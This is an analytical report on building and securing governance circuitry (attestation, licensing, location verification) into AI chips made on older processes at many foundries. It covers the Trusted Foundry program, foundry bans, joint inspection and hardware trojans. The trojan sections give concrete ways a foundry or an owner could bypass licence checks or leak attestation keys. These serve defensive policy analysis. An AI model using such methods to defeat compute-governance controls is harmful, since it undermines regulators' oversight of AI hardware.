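# Trusted fabrication of governance circuitry on AI chips made on older processes at many foundries

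## What governance circuitry is, and where unconventional AI chips are made

Governance circuitry is logic on an AI chip that lets an outside party, such as a regulator or a treaty partner, check facts about the chip or limit its use. Proposed designs have up to three functions. In attestation, the chip signs a statement about its identity and the code it runs. In usage licensing, the chip works only while it holds a valid license. In location verification, the chip answers timed messages from distant servers, and the delay in each reply sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from that server.

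Much of the interest in governance circuitry comes from export controls, because officials have no reliable way to learn who holds a chip after export. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes one smuggling case. The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and shipped them to China.

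Most designs for governance circuitry are meant for digital accelerators such as Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors and comes from a factory that very few firms could match. Other AI chips include analog chips, which compute with continuous voltages and currents; photonic chips, which compute with light; and neuromorphic chips, which use circuits loosely modelled on neurons that exchange brief pulses. Many of these are made on mature nodes, meaning manufacturing processes of the 28 nanometre (nm) generation or older. Many foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) offer such processes. Whether anyone can trust governance circuitry on such a chip depends first on who handles the design as it is turned into a physical chip.

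### From a design to a packaged chip

The chipmaker, the firm that designs and sells the chip, begins with code that describes how data moves between the chip's registers. Design software turns the code into a netlist, a list of the circuit's gates and the connections between them. More software arranges the gates and wires into a layout file, a geometric drawing of every layer, usually in a format called GDSII. For this step the chipmaker needs a design kit from the foundry, which contains the factory's design rules and a library of standard cells, ready-made layouts of single logic gates. *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by Flashbots, a research company that works on cryptographic systems, puts the cost of the software licences at up to millions of dollars a year. Most chipmakers license some parts, such as memory controllers, from specialist firms, so the design team may not fully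 know its own chip.

The layout file then goes to the foundry. The foundry, or a mask shop working for it, makes a patterned plate called a mask for each layer. The chipmaker pays a fixed cost for the full mask set once per design. The foundry uses the masks to print the patterns onto a silicon wafer layer by layer. Packaging firms cut the wafer into dies, mount them, connect them to pins and test them. Flashbots counts as many as ten parties with access to the chip during packaging and testing. At some point in this process, either circuitry on the chip generates its secret key or an external machine writes the key in.

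The handover of the layout file matters most. Until then, the chipmaker can inspect the whole design in a form that engineers and software can read. The foundry then has a complete drawing of the chip and sole control of the machines that print it. A packaging firm receives finished silicon and can hardly add a gate, but it might copy a key that is not yet protected. Intel and a few others both design and make chips, which removes the handover between firms but means an outside party must trust one company for everything.

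### What each function needs in silicon

Attestation needs a private key that the owner, meaning whoever holds and runs the finished chip, cannot read. It also needs a signature engine to use the key and a way to measure the firmware at start-up. Engineers put these in a root of trust, a small block that also checks the first code the chip runs. A verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it along with a fingerprint of its firmware, and the verifier checks the signature against a registry of public keys.

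Location verification uses the same key and engine, and the server times the chip's reply. If the reply arrives after a time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Each millisecond the engine takes to sign adds 150 km to this bound, unless the server can safely subtract the signing time. The owner can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Copying the key is a much more serious threat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an owner who can read the key can load it into a second chip in a permitted country and let that chip answer.

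Licensing is more complicated. O'Gara and colleagues divide it into the licence, a meter that counts work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licensed amount runs out. The licence carries the chip's number, so that the owner cannot use it on another chip, and its own serial number, so that the owner cannot use it twice. The chip must keep the last serial number when the power is cut, which requires flash memory or fuses that the chip burns one at a time. Mature nodes have an advantage here because foundries offer flash on the same die at 40 nm and older, but have largely failed to bring it to the newest processes.

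*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed circuit. Each security block holds a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a 128-bit random number and sends it to the licensing authority, which signs it. The block then checks the signature against a public key permanently wired into the circuit. A valid licence raises the allowance, and each operation lowers it by one. At zero, the block halts essential logic, such as an adder or a data-routing switch. Because the block only checks signatures and never makes them, it stores no secret for an owner to steal, whereas attestation and location verification require a stored secret.

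These circuits are small. Petrie puts the signature check at about 9,000 gates, the random-number generator at about 70 transistors, and the whole block at under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. His supporting figure of 20 square micrometres for a hardened encryption core at 40 nm looks wrong, because that area has room for only a few dozen gates and the smallest such cores need around two thousand. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) also doubts the 40,000-transistor budget, because smartcard makers devote considerable area to defences against side channels (information that leaks through power use, timing or electromagnetic emission) and against deliberately induced errors.

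Petrie's blocks take up much more area on an old process. At 180 nm a foundry fits very roughly 100,000 gates into a square millimetre, so one block would need about a tenth of a square millimetre. The electronic die of ACCEL, a photonic and analog chip from Tsinghua University in Beijing, measures about 4.7 square millimetres. One block would take up about 2 per cent of it, which is tolerable, but ten thousand blocks would need around 200 times the area of the die. A chip of this kind therefore has room for governance circuitry, but not for the massive redundancy that Petrie's security argument depends on.

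It is also unclear what the block should switch off. ACCEL does most of its arithmetic in etched glass plates that bend light and contain no transistors, so a gate could act only on the controller, the weight memory or the analog readout. Metering is difficult too. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes counting clock cycles, which every AI chip can track. ACCEL takes 36 cycles to sort an image into one of three classes, and its developers count at least 328 million operations in that time, or about 9 million per cycle. Their more conservative measure, based on how many operations an ordinary digital network would need for the same accuracy, gives about 600,000 per cycle. A regulator could still meter cycles on such a chip, but would have to decide separately for each design how much computation a cycle represents.

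Ansari's taxonomy, the broadest assessment of readiness, covers 20 mechanisms (seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement) and grades each from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". The currently deployable mechanisms all work without governance circuitry: cloud billing records, workload classifiers, power monitoring, customs data, physical inspection, access control by cloud providers, export controls and reporting duties. Location checks in software count as near-term, as does attestation that builds on the secure hardware already in commercial chips. On-chip metering, hardware off-switches and attestation that could withstand a state that physically possesses the chip still require research. The near-term grades depend on features that the H100 already has, such as factory-set keys and signed firmware. For an analog chip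 whose designers start without those features, the same mechanisms are further from deployment than the grades suggest.

### Four failures and who causes them

A foundry can add a hardware trojan, which is a deliberate and hidden change to the circuit. The trojan might weaken the random-number generator until its numbers repeat and old licences work again. Every chip made from the same masks would carry the flaw, and the chipmaker might never learn of it. Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because those attacks do not scale. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a sample of the finished chips. Flashbots observe that comparing the chips only with one another would not be enough, because all of them may contain the same trojan. The inspector also needs a drawing from a source that the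 foundry does not control.

The chipmaker can leave the governance circuit out of the design. An inspector who then compares the silicon with the chipmaker's layout file will find a match, because the layout lacks the circuit too. To catch the omission, someone has to check the design against a requirement to include the circuit, and someone needs the power to impose that requirement. Petrie's list of attacks doesn't include omission. He treats adding the circuit blocks as routine, since chipmakers already buy many parts from other firms. His list does include a milder version, in which the chip contains the blocks but an owner finds a way to do useful work that bypasses them all. His answer is to audit the layout and confirm that several blocks guard every path.

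A rival or an owner can reverse-engineer the circuit, recovering its design from the finished chip. The harm depends on whether the scheme relies on secrecy. A licence check with a public key loses little security when an outsider learns how it works, but a scheme in which all chips share one secret may fail completely. Honest inspectors also use reverse engineering, with much the same microscopes. Flashbots note that smaller features make trojans harder to find and chips harder to probe. A mature node should therefore help both inspectors and attackers, but which gains more is an open question for any particular design.

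An owner can defeat the circuit physically, without changing the design or hiding the attack. Fault injection disturbs a running chip, for example with a voltage spike or a laser, to cause a useful error such as accepting a false licence. A focused ion beam can cut and rejoin individual wires. Petrie expects processes below 7 nm to give some protection against this, because their features are finer than most common ion-beam tools can edit, but chips made at 180 nm lack that protection. The remaining defence is that the owner has to repeat the work on every chip, which Ansari judges implausible for thousands of chips, even with a state's resources. This defence fails if one key works on every chip, because the owner then has to extract it only once.

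### Which chips, and which foundries

Unconventional chips can be made on old processes because their main components gain relatively little from smaller features. A common analog design is the crossbar, a grid of wires with a resistive memory cell at each crossing. If the cell at row *i* and column *j* has conductance *G<sub>ij</sub>*, and the chip applies voltages *V<sub>j</sub>* to the columns, the current that collects in row *i* is *I<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *G<sub>ij</sub>V<sub>j</sub>*. The crossbar therefore multiplies a matrix by a vector, the main operation in a neural network, in one physical step. Its accuracy depends on how precisely the cells hold their values and on the converters that turn currents back into numbers. Smaller transistors improve the cells comparatively little. In photonic chips, the wavelength of the light, typically above a micrometre, sets the scale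 of the parts.

Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, call low precision the central bottleneck of analog computing. They address it by refining a rough analog answer over several rounds. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), a survey of the field, places resistive crossbars mainly in edge devices, which run AI outside the data centre.

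The table below tests the premise that such chips come from mature nodes at many foundries. Entries for commercial products and for the IBM and Intel chips are based on the companies' own accounts and trade reporting, so they are less reliable than a teardown would be. The last column gives the latest status with a firm date, which may have changed for some projects by late 2026.

| Chip and developer | Type | Process | Foundry | Latest dated status |
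|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEL, Tsinghua University | Photonic and analog | 180 nm electronics, etched glass optics | SMIC (China) | Research device, 2023 |
| Matrix solver, Peking University | Analog, resistive memory | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Research device, 2025 |
| Differential-equation solver, academic group | Analog, resistive memory | 180 nm | Unconfirmed | Research device, 2025 |
| M1076, Mythic | Analog, flash memory | 40 nm | Unconfirmed | Commercial launch, 2021 |
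| Akida AKD1000, BrainChip | Digital neuromorphic | 28 nm | TSMC (Taiwan) | On sale, 2022 |
| PACE, Lightelligence | Photonic | 28 nm electronics, 65 nm photonics | Unconfirmed | Demonstration, 2025 |
| Native Processing Unit, Q.ANT | Photonic, lithium niobate | No standard node | IMS Chips (Germany) | Early commercial systems, 2025 |
| Photonic processor, Lightmatter | Photonic | 12 nm control dies, coarser photonic dies | GlobalFoundries (US) | Demonstration, 2025 |
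| NorthPole, IBM | Digital, brain-inspired | 12 nm | GlobalFoundries (US) | Research chip, 2023 |
| Loihi 2, Intel | Digital neuromorphic | Intel 4 (7 nm class) | Intel (US) | Research chip, 2021 |

Five of the ten chips are clearly made on mature nodes: ACCEL, the differential-equation solver, Mythic's chip, Akida and PACE. Q.ANT's chip is effectively a sixth, because it is made on a converted older production line. Lightmatter's processor combines old and newer dies, NorthPole and Loihi 2 are not on mature nodes, and Peking University's solver can't yet be placed. The premise therefore holds for most of the analog and photonic designs but fails for part of the neuromorphic group, whose chips are often ordinary digital logic in an unusual arrangement. The part of the premise about China has less support, since only ACCEL has a confirmed Chinese foundry. Still, Tom's Hardware's *China's AI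 Analog Chip Claimed To Be 3.7X Faster Than Nvidia's A100* notes how relaxed the lithography is for this generation of photonic analog chips, and many factories in and outside China could make a 180 nm design.

In the differential-equation solver described in *Efficient lattice field theory simulation using adaptive normalizing flow* (2025), the 180 nm array handles only the matrix multiplication, and a Xilinx ZC706, a standard digital board that any laboratory can buy, does the rest. A licence check would be easy to add to the board but also easy to bypass, because an owner could connect the array to a different board unless the array was designed to authenticate the board it is connected to.

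Together, these chips make up a very small part of AI computing. There seems to be no published estimate of their share, but well under 1 per cent is a safe guess, because half of the entries in the table are research devices or chips and the commercial ones mostly serve small or specialised tasks. By contrast, O'Gara and colleagues describe frontier developers training on more than 100,000 H100s. They also cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, and they recommend monitoring only the highest-risk hardware. On that principle, nearly everything in the table would be exempt today. The case for considering these chips now depends on their improving. Peking University mentions a processing rate 1,000 times that of the H100 for its solver, but only "with future improvements".

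If that happened, the foundries involved would be a very different group from the one assumed in governance proposals. The market-research firm TrendForce estimated in October 2023 that China held about 29 per cent of the world's foundry capacity at 28 nm and older, and forecast 33 per cent by 2027. That forecast is three years old, and Chinese foundries such as SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip have kept building, so the current share could be higher. The share of capacity located in China also differs from the share held by Chinese companies, because the Taiwanese foundries TSMC and UMC run factories on the mainland. Either share is weak evidence of where any one AI chip is made, since most of that capacity goes into chips for power control, displays, cars and appliances.

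Ansari counts three leading-edge firms, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and fewer than two dozen facilities able to make chips below 14 nm as of 2023. The governance proposals depend on this concentration. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argues that only a few countries would need to coordinate to get governance mechanisms into every cutting-edge AI chip, because a small group of allies controls the whole supply chain. Ansari warns that the concentration may not last, because China is investing heavily to end its dependence, while the mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development and about four more years to spread. Production of 180 nm chips is not concentrated in this way. A chipmaker who disliked one foundry's conditions could take the design to another country, but would have to redraw the layout for a new design kit and buy new masks.

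## The US Trusted Foundry program: certifying the factory

The US Defense Department has faced a version of this problem for more than twenty years. It needs custom chips for weapons and intelligence systems, orders them in small numbers, and depends on commercial factories that could alter them. It has responded mainly by certifying the factories through the Trusted Foundry program.

### From IBM to GlobalFoundries

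In 2004 the department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, set up an office to secure access to trustworthy chips and signed a contract with IBM, according to the National Academies' workshop record, *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016). A Pentagon agency, the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), became responsible for accrediting other suppliers. In 2012 the department formalised a rule that military programs must use accredited suppliers for any critical chip designed or made specially for them. In *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort* (2007), Collins, then a deputy director at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, called the program an interim measure on a "take or pay" basis. Under such an arrangement, the government pays for a minimum amount of production whether or not it uses it.

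In late 2014 IBM announced that it would sell its chip business to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned foundry company. The sale voided the security clearances at both IBM plants in the program because of who would own them, not because anyone had found a fault in a chip. During the government's review, officials obtained a promise of uninterrupted service until at least 2018. By January 2016 the Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2016) listed both plants, in Vermont and New York, under GlobalFoundries' name.

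GlobalFoundries still holds the central contract. The Trusted Access Program Office manages it, lists yearly options through 2033, and is reviewing other facilities. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries Lands $3.1 Billion 10-Year U.S. Government Contract* reports that the contract is worth up to $3.1 billion over ten years, but that the initial commitment was only $17.3 million. Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023) reports that DMEA accredited the company's plant in Malta, New York, including its 12 nm process, in 2023.

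### What accreditation covers

DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence that comes from "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. The agency grants separate accreditations for design, mask making, wafer production, later processing, packaging and testing. It also accredits brokers and the aggregators that combine several customers' designs on one wafer.

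A supplier needs security clearances for its site and staff, a documented chain of custody, controls on its manufacturing process, and internal and external audits. Chesebrough (2023), in *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, adds that suppliers log materials and people and keep work within sight of a monitor. If a governance circuit were made this way, cleared staff would handle the layout file, masks and wafers, and record each handover. A dishonest employee could still change the circuit, but would have to do it while being watched and without creating a mismatch in the records.

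Accreditation does not include a search of the finished chip for hidden circuits. Accredited firms test chips, but ordinary tests only establish that a chip performs its intended functions. In Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits*, Collins warned that an extra 1,000 transistors would probably escape notice in a chip with a billion, especially if they activated only at a set time or after a particular event.

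A trustworthy factory can also be given a bad design to build. Participants in the National Academies workshop complained that suppliers of embedded systems rarely share design documents, even for critical parts such as random-number generators. Factory accreditation would not fix a weak generator in Petrie's licensing scheme.

The rule has gaps even inside the Pentagon. It covers only custom chips, but one workshop participant pointed out that off-the-shelf parts make up most of the electronics in critical military systems. It also binds the department's offices but not their contractors, so officials have to write it into each contract. Another participant said lax enforcement by those offices was one of the biggest problems. A similar rule for AI chips would miss most commercial products, because their makers sell the same chip to many customers.

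### How much accredited capacity exists

According to 2015 congressional testimony quoted by the National Academies, 72 suppliers were accredited, and 22 of them could provide "full-service trusted foundry capabilities". The latest count, from DMEA outreach contractor Chesebrough, is 83 suppliers in September 2023, including 16 foundries, with 193 accredited services in total. These figures don't show that foundry capacity fell, because Chesebrough's categories add up to only 74 suppliers and "foundry" may be a narrower label than "full-service".

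Very little of this capacity was at the leading edge. *Trusted and Assured Microelectronics* (2017), part of the Office of the Secretary of Defense's budget papers for fiscal 2018, described a single accredited state-of-the-art foundry, on which about 30 per cent of major defence programs relied. The department could choose among suppliers of older chips, but had no accredited alternative to this foundry for its most advanced ones.

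The position is better for unconventional AI chips. A chart in Chesebrough (2024), a later talk with the same title, shows trusted suppliers at nodes from 3 micrometres down to 12 nm. The chart includes 180 nm, which ACCEL's electronics use, and 40 nm, which Mythic uses, but not 28 nm, which BrainChip's Akida uses.

Besides a matching node, analog chips may require flash or resistive memory on the same die, and photonic chips may require lithium niobate or special waveguides. GlobalFoundries' *Multi Project Wafer Program* includes a 45 nm silicon photonics process, but the schedule does not show which processes customers can order in a trusted version, so a chipmaker would have to check each one.

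### Why the Pentagon turned to testing

The department was the largest single buyer of American chips in the 1960s and 1970s, but by the time of Defense One's report it accounted for less than 1 per cent of US demand. Foundries had little reason to reorganise a plant around such small orders. Brian Cohen of the Institute for Defense Analyses told Congress that large foreign firms could not readily get security clearances for their sites and staff in any case. The IBM sale then showed the risk of relying on a single supplier. At the 2016 workshop, Kerry Bernstein of DARPA said the trusted foundry era was over for advanced processes.

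The alternative was measured assurance, which relies on evidence about the chip and its design, so the factory does not need a clearance. For fiscal 2018, the Office of the Secretary of Defense requested $83.6 million for this work and moved the money out of the Trusted Foundry budget. About half was for government laboratories, which would take some chips apart, screen others without destroying them, and check designs, netlists and firmware. The other half was for new methods, such as ways to hide a chip's purpose from the foundry or divide its manufacture.

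Supporters could argue that measurement might catch a change made by a cleared insider, which no clearance can rule out. They could add that it would let the department have military designs made in commercial factories, including those abroad, and end its dependence on one company remaining under acceptable ownership. The DARPA speaker also argued that technical solutions would be cheaper and quicker than new rules, which a Pentagon official estimated can take two years to write and two more to carry out.

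The objections were mostly about whether the measurements would work. Collins warned in 2007 that reverse engineering could not reliably find unwanted changes, and he told Defense One that taking one chip apart could take six months. Ten years later, the Office of the Secretary of Defense still listed chips below 45 nm as a challenge for its laboratories, along with the time each analysis took. Analysts also need to know the intended design to compare a chip against it. Testing a chip after manufacture can't stop a foundry from copying the design, which is why Chesebrough calls accreditation the current standard for confidentiality.

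Measured assurance suits governance circuitry better than it suits weapons. The Pentagon wants to keep the function of many chips secret, whereas a licence check that uses a public key can stay secure even if its design is published. The 45 nm limit also matters less, because a 180 nm chip is well within what the laboratories could examine in 2017. The main exception is the secret key used for attestation or location verification. Inspecting the circuit cannot reveal whether somebody copied the key while it was being written to the chip, so that step still needs trustworthy people or a key that the chip generates itself.

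In practice, the department added measurement and kept accreditation. The rule on custom military chips is still in force, and DMEA later accredited the Malta plant. In its notice for a later foundry contract, *Trusted Foundry Access III*, DMEA asks for "measurably secure" manufacturing, which suggests that officials now want both kinds of evidence from the same supplier.

### Excluding named companies

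Congress took the opposite approach in section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023. From 23 December 2027, federal agencies may not buy products or services that contain chips from three Chinese companies: the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The proposed rule to implement the ban, the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), was open for comment until 20 April 2026. No final rule appears to have been issued yet.

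The ban covers much more than the Trusted Foundry rule. The National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips* says it would apply to off-the-shelf goods and even the smallest purchases, although contractors could still use the banned chips in much of their own business. The government doesn't need a laboratory to enforce the ban, but suppliers have to find out who made every chip in their products. The law firm Wiley warns in *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* that the costs could be substantial and that some firms may have to redesign their products.

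Excluding foundries is a crude way to protect governance circuitry because the ban depends only on which company made the chip. Federal agencies could not buy a chip like ACCEL from SMIC even if its governance circuit were flawless. Unless the government also banned Hua Hong and Nexchip, agencies could buy the same design from them even if nobody had checked the circuit.

Excluding another country's suppliers can also prompt that country to do the same. In June 2026 China barred its government bodies from buying the products of 46 US companies (Hsiao 2026, *China bars govt purchases of products from 46 US firms*). The two bans divide government markets by the supplier's nationality but give neither side any evidence about an individual chip.

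### Why US accreditation would not travel

The Trusted Foundry program works, as far as it does, because the Pentagon is the customer. It can pay for clearances, guarantee orders and refuse chips from elsewhere. An AI regulator usually buys no chips. A chipmaker that uses a Chinese foundry would bear the cost of moving its design to an accredited one, and would gain nothing unless its customers cared about accreditation. Government purchasing could provide little incentive, because governments account for only about 2 per cent of world semiconductor demand, according to industry figures that Chesebrough reproduces. A ban on the sale of AI chips from unaccredited foundries would be a stronger incentive, but only for chipmakers that want to sell in the countries that impose it.

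Chinese buyers have good reason to reject the accreditation. The NSA helped to found the program, and the US government grants the clearances it depends on. DMEA also expects trusted sources to protect chips from unauthorised reverse engineering and from "evaluation of their possible vulnerabilities", which a suspicious foreign buyer would want to carry out. The US government showed similar distrust of foreign control in the case of GlobalFoundries, where a change to foreign ownership was enough to void the clearances of plants the government had trusted for a decade.

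### What a jointly inspected foundry would need

An agreement between rival states would need a factory that both could check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors locate AI chips, either in data centres or by monitoring fabrication plants, and then track them. It adds that if the tracking relies on governance circuitry, someone must make sure that new chips contain the correct mechanisms and resist tampering. The table below extrapolates from the Trusted Foundry's requirements to what such a factory might need.

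| Trusted Foundry practice | Possible joint version |
|---|---|
| One government clears the staff | Inspectors from both states watch the critical steps together |
| An accredited firm makes the masks | Both states compare the masks with an agreed layout file and seal them between runs |
| The supplier keeps custody records | Both states count masks, wafers and dies, including scrap |
| Tests confirm the intended functions | Each state takes random finished chips to its own laboratory |
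| The supplier blocks reverse engineering | Both states may reverse-engineer the governance circuit |

The counting is needed because random sampling alone would take a lot of laboratory work. If the foundry changed the only mask set, every chip would carry the change and a few samples might be enough. But if it kept a second, altered set and used it for 1 per cent of production, inspectors would have to pick about 300 chips at random for a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one. Examining them at the pace Collins described would take up to 150 years, although several laboratories could share the work and would only need to examine the governance circuit. Control of the masks and wafers makes a second set harder to use, so a smaller sample can give reasonable confidence.

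Access would be hard to negotiate. Most mature foundries make chips for many customers, who would object to foreign inspectors seeing their designs. A foundry could reserve certain machines or weeks for AI chips, but small orders would then have to cover the cost of idle equipment as well as the inspectors. Both states would also have to agree on the layout file before production began, because even perfect masks would reproduce a design flaw that only one side knew about.

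Factories outside the scheme are a greater difficulty. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips partly because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, which is much less true at 180 nm. Even if both states jointly inspected one foundry and had good evidence about its products, another foundry could make the same accelerator without the governance circuit. An agreement would therefore also have to require data centres to use only chips from inspected plants, and place inspectors on site to look for other chips. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programs, which can test claims about chip production and might expose an undeclared factory.

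## What a foundry could change: hardware trojans and DARPA's TRUST program

Clearances, custody records and joint inspections all guard against someone at the foundry altering the circuit before the factory prints it. How much protection a governance scheme needs depends on how hard such a change is to make, how hard it is to find, and how likely anyone is to try. Researchers have studied the first two factors mainly by building the attacks themselves.

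### A trigger and an effect

A typical hardware trojan combines trigger circuitry, which waits for a particular condition, with payload circuitry, which then changes what the chip does. According to *T-TER* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019), payloads in published designs leak information, alter the chip's internal state or disable the chip. Some trojans have no trigger and are always active.

The payload of a trojan in Petrie's licence check could be a single OR gate. When the licence-checking block accepts a signature, it raises an internal wire that adds to the usage allowance. A foundry could add a circuit that compares 64 bits of the incoming signature with a hidden value and raises the same wire when they match. An owner who knew the hidden value could submit it in place of a signature indefinitely, while a tester would see the block accept good licences and reject bad ones.

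Ordinary testing has almost no chance of finding this trojan. A random 64-bit value has a 1 in 2<sup>64</sup> chance of matching the hidden one, or about 1 in 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. At a billion random values a second, a match takes about 585 years on average. Trying the values in order would halve the time, but a real licence block would be much slower than a billion attempts a second. Standard factory tests are also poorly suited, because engineers generate them from the original netlist. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) points out that this netlist doesn't contain the trojan's gates.

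But the trigger takes up space. A simple comparator needs 127 gates, 64 to compare the bits and 63 to combine the results. A foundry that wired in the hidden value could save perhaps a quarter of them. Petrie's signature check has about 9,000 gates, so the full comparator would add about 1.4 per cent. At 180 nm, the full comparator would cover a square roughly 36 micrometres on a side. An inspector with a microscope and a correct drawing would almost certainly notice it, so attackers have good reason to shrink the trigger or do without one.

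### Changing the doping and leaving the wires alone

Becker and colleagues designed a trojan that adds no logic gates. Foundries make transistors by implanting traces of other elements, called dopants, in the silicon. The type of dopant determines whether negative or positive charges carry the current. The researchers could fix a logic gate's output at one value, whatever its input, by swapping the dopant in parts of the gate. The metal wiring and the transistor gates, which inspectors normally photograph, stayed as the designer drew them.

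They applied the method to a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. This generator encrypts a changing 128-bit value with a changing 128-bit key. The trojan fixes the whole key and all but a few bits of the value. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) works through the case in which 32 bits stay free and the attacker fixes the other 224 of the 256 storage cells. The generator can then produce only about 4.3 billion different numbers. Its output still passes the standard statistical tests because the cipher scrambles the few bits that do change.

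The altered generator also passes its built-in self-test. At every start-up, the chip feeds a fixed series of inputs through the circuit and compresses the responses into a 32-bit checksum. An attacker who knows the inputs can simulate different fixed values until one gives the correct checksum, which takes about 2 billion attempts on average.

In Petrie's scheme, an owner who had saved 1,000 old licences and could restart the block once a second would wait about 50 days on average for a random number that matched one of them. Leaving fewer bits free would shorten the wait but make the generator more likely to fail the statistical tests. Petrie's own generator is less exposed to this attack because it has only about 70 transistors, too few for a cipher, so fixed bits would probably show up in the numbers the block sends out.

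Becker and colleagues expected their change to escape optical inspection. Within a year, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that an electron microscope can distinguish the dopants, because regions with different electrical connections appear brighter or darker. Their test chip hid its function by the same principle. The inspector has to photograph the layer where the wires touch the silicon, which takes up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. That could be prohibitive for a whole processor, but much less so for a governance block covering a tenth of a square millimetre.

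Dubrova and colleagues propose a cheaper defence, in which the self-test's inputs depend on a key that the user or a trusted third party programs into the chip after manufacture. An attacker at the foundry could not then work out the right fixed values in advance. A regulator could hold the key. This defence would not help if the foundry also altered the self-test circuit, a weakness that Becker and colleagues see in all built-in detectors.

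### The A2 trojan and guard wires

In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) replaced the large digital trigger with a capacitor. Each time a chosen, rarely used wire switches, a little charge moves onto the capacitor. Occasional switching has no effect because the charge leaks away. If a program, even one with no special privileges, makes the wire switch many times in quick succession, the capacitor fills and the circuit changes a bit that controls the program's privileges. The trojan needs only two extra cells (the capacitor and one logic gate).

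Such a trigger would suit a licence check because the owner controls the check's inputs. For example, the capacitor could charge each time the block rejected a licence. An owner could then set off the trojan by submitting thousands of bad licences in a burst, but a tester who submitted only a few would just see them rejected. A simulation that treats every wire as 0 or 1 would not show the charge building up.

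Trippel and colleagues defend against A2 by changing the layout before it goes to the foundry. A trojan of this kind has to connect to an important wire, such as the output of the licence check, or run directly beside it. The designer therefore surrounds those wires with guard wires, which an attacker would have to cut or move. After manufacture, a tester sends an electrical pulse down each guard wire and times the reflections to check whether the wire's length or shape has changed. The added wiring has an overhead of about 1 per cent. The evidence that it stops A2 comes from software analysis of layouts, so the method still needs to be tested on chips that have been altered.

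Another defence is to fill every unused space on the chip with working cells that a tester can later check, as University of Florida's *Hardware Trojan Detection & Prevention* describes. Trippel and colleagues object that designers normally fill only 60 to 80 per cent of a layout, because the wires need the rest. In a companion study, *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019), they analysed more than 60 layouts of three designs. Existing defences, even where they helped, left from tens to thousands of ways to insert known trojans. A governance block is small enough for a designer to pack unusually tightly, but the foundry could still place a trojan elsewhere on the die and run a wire to the block, so the designer would also need to add guard wires.

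### An hour's work on a finished layout

A dishonest foundry employee would have only the layout file and a limited time to alter it. Foundries usually take about three months to deliver chips, and preparing the file is a small part of that. Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, measured how long the attack takes. They made a 65 nm chip with four encryption circuits and added a trojan to each, using a standard design-software feature for late corrections.

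Recovering the netlist from the layout took 17 minutes, estimating the circuits' speed and power took 48, and inserting all four trojans took 6. The total of 1 hour 11 minutes excludes the time an attacker would need to find the encryption circuit and its key. Perez and Pagliarini already knew where to look because they had designed the chip. They argue that AES, the most common encryption standard, is easy to recognise because of its regular structure, but concede that other ciphers would be harder.

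Making many copies of a governance block would not stop a foundry from altering them all. At the measured speed of a minute and a half per block, an employee could use software to alter all ten thousand of Petrie's blocks in about ten days. The extra circuitry would be easier to notice, but the employee wouldn't need any new skill.

Each trojan contains a ring of gates that switches on when the encryption circuit finishes. Two bits of the secret key set the ring's speed, and the speed determines how much current it draws. Anyone measuring the chip's power supply can read the key two bits at a time. For the test, the researchers programmed a known pattern into the first eight bits of the key and looked for four matching steps in the current. They found the steps in all four circuits on all 25 chips.

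This demonstration is the most worrying one for attestation and location verification, because the owner controls the chip's power supply and could use the key to fake the chip's location. Reading the key from a working accelerator would be harder than in the laboratory, because the smaller trojans drew only tens of microwatts and the researchers switched off the other encryption circuits while they measured. An owner would have to idle most of the accelerator or average many readings.

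Perez and Pagliarini accept that taking a chip apart would probably reveal their trojan, but note that chip companies don't routinely do this. Electrical measurements are less reliable. In simulation the trojan raised the idle power of one AES circuit by about 4 per cent, but the finished chips varied by about 8 per cent around their average. A tester would do better to look for the repeated change in current after each encryption, although an attacker could make the trojan trigger less often.

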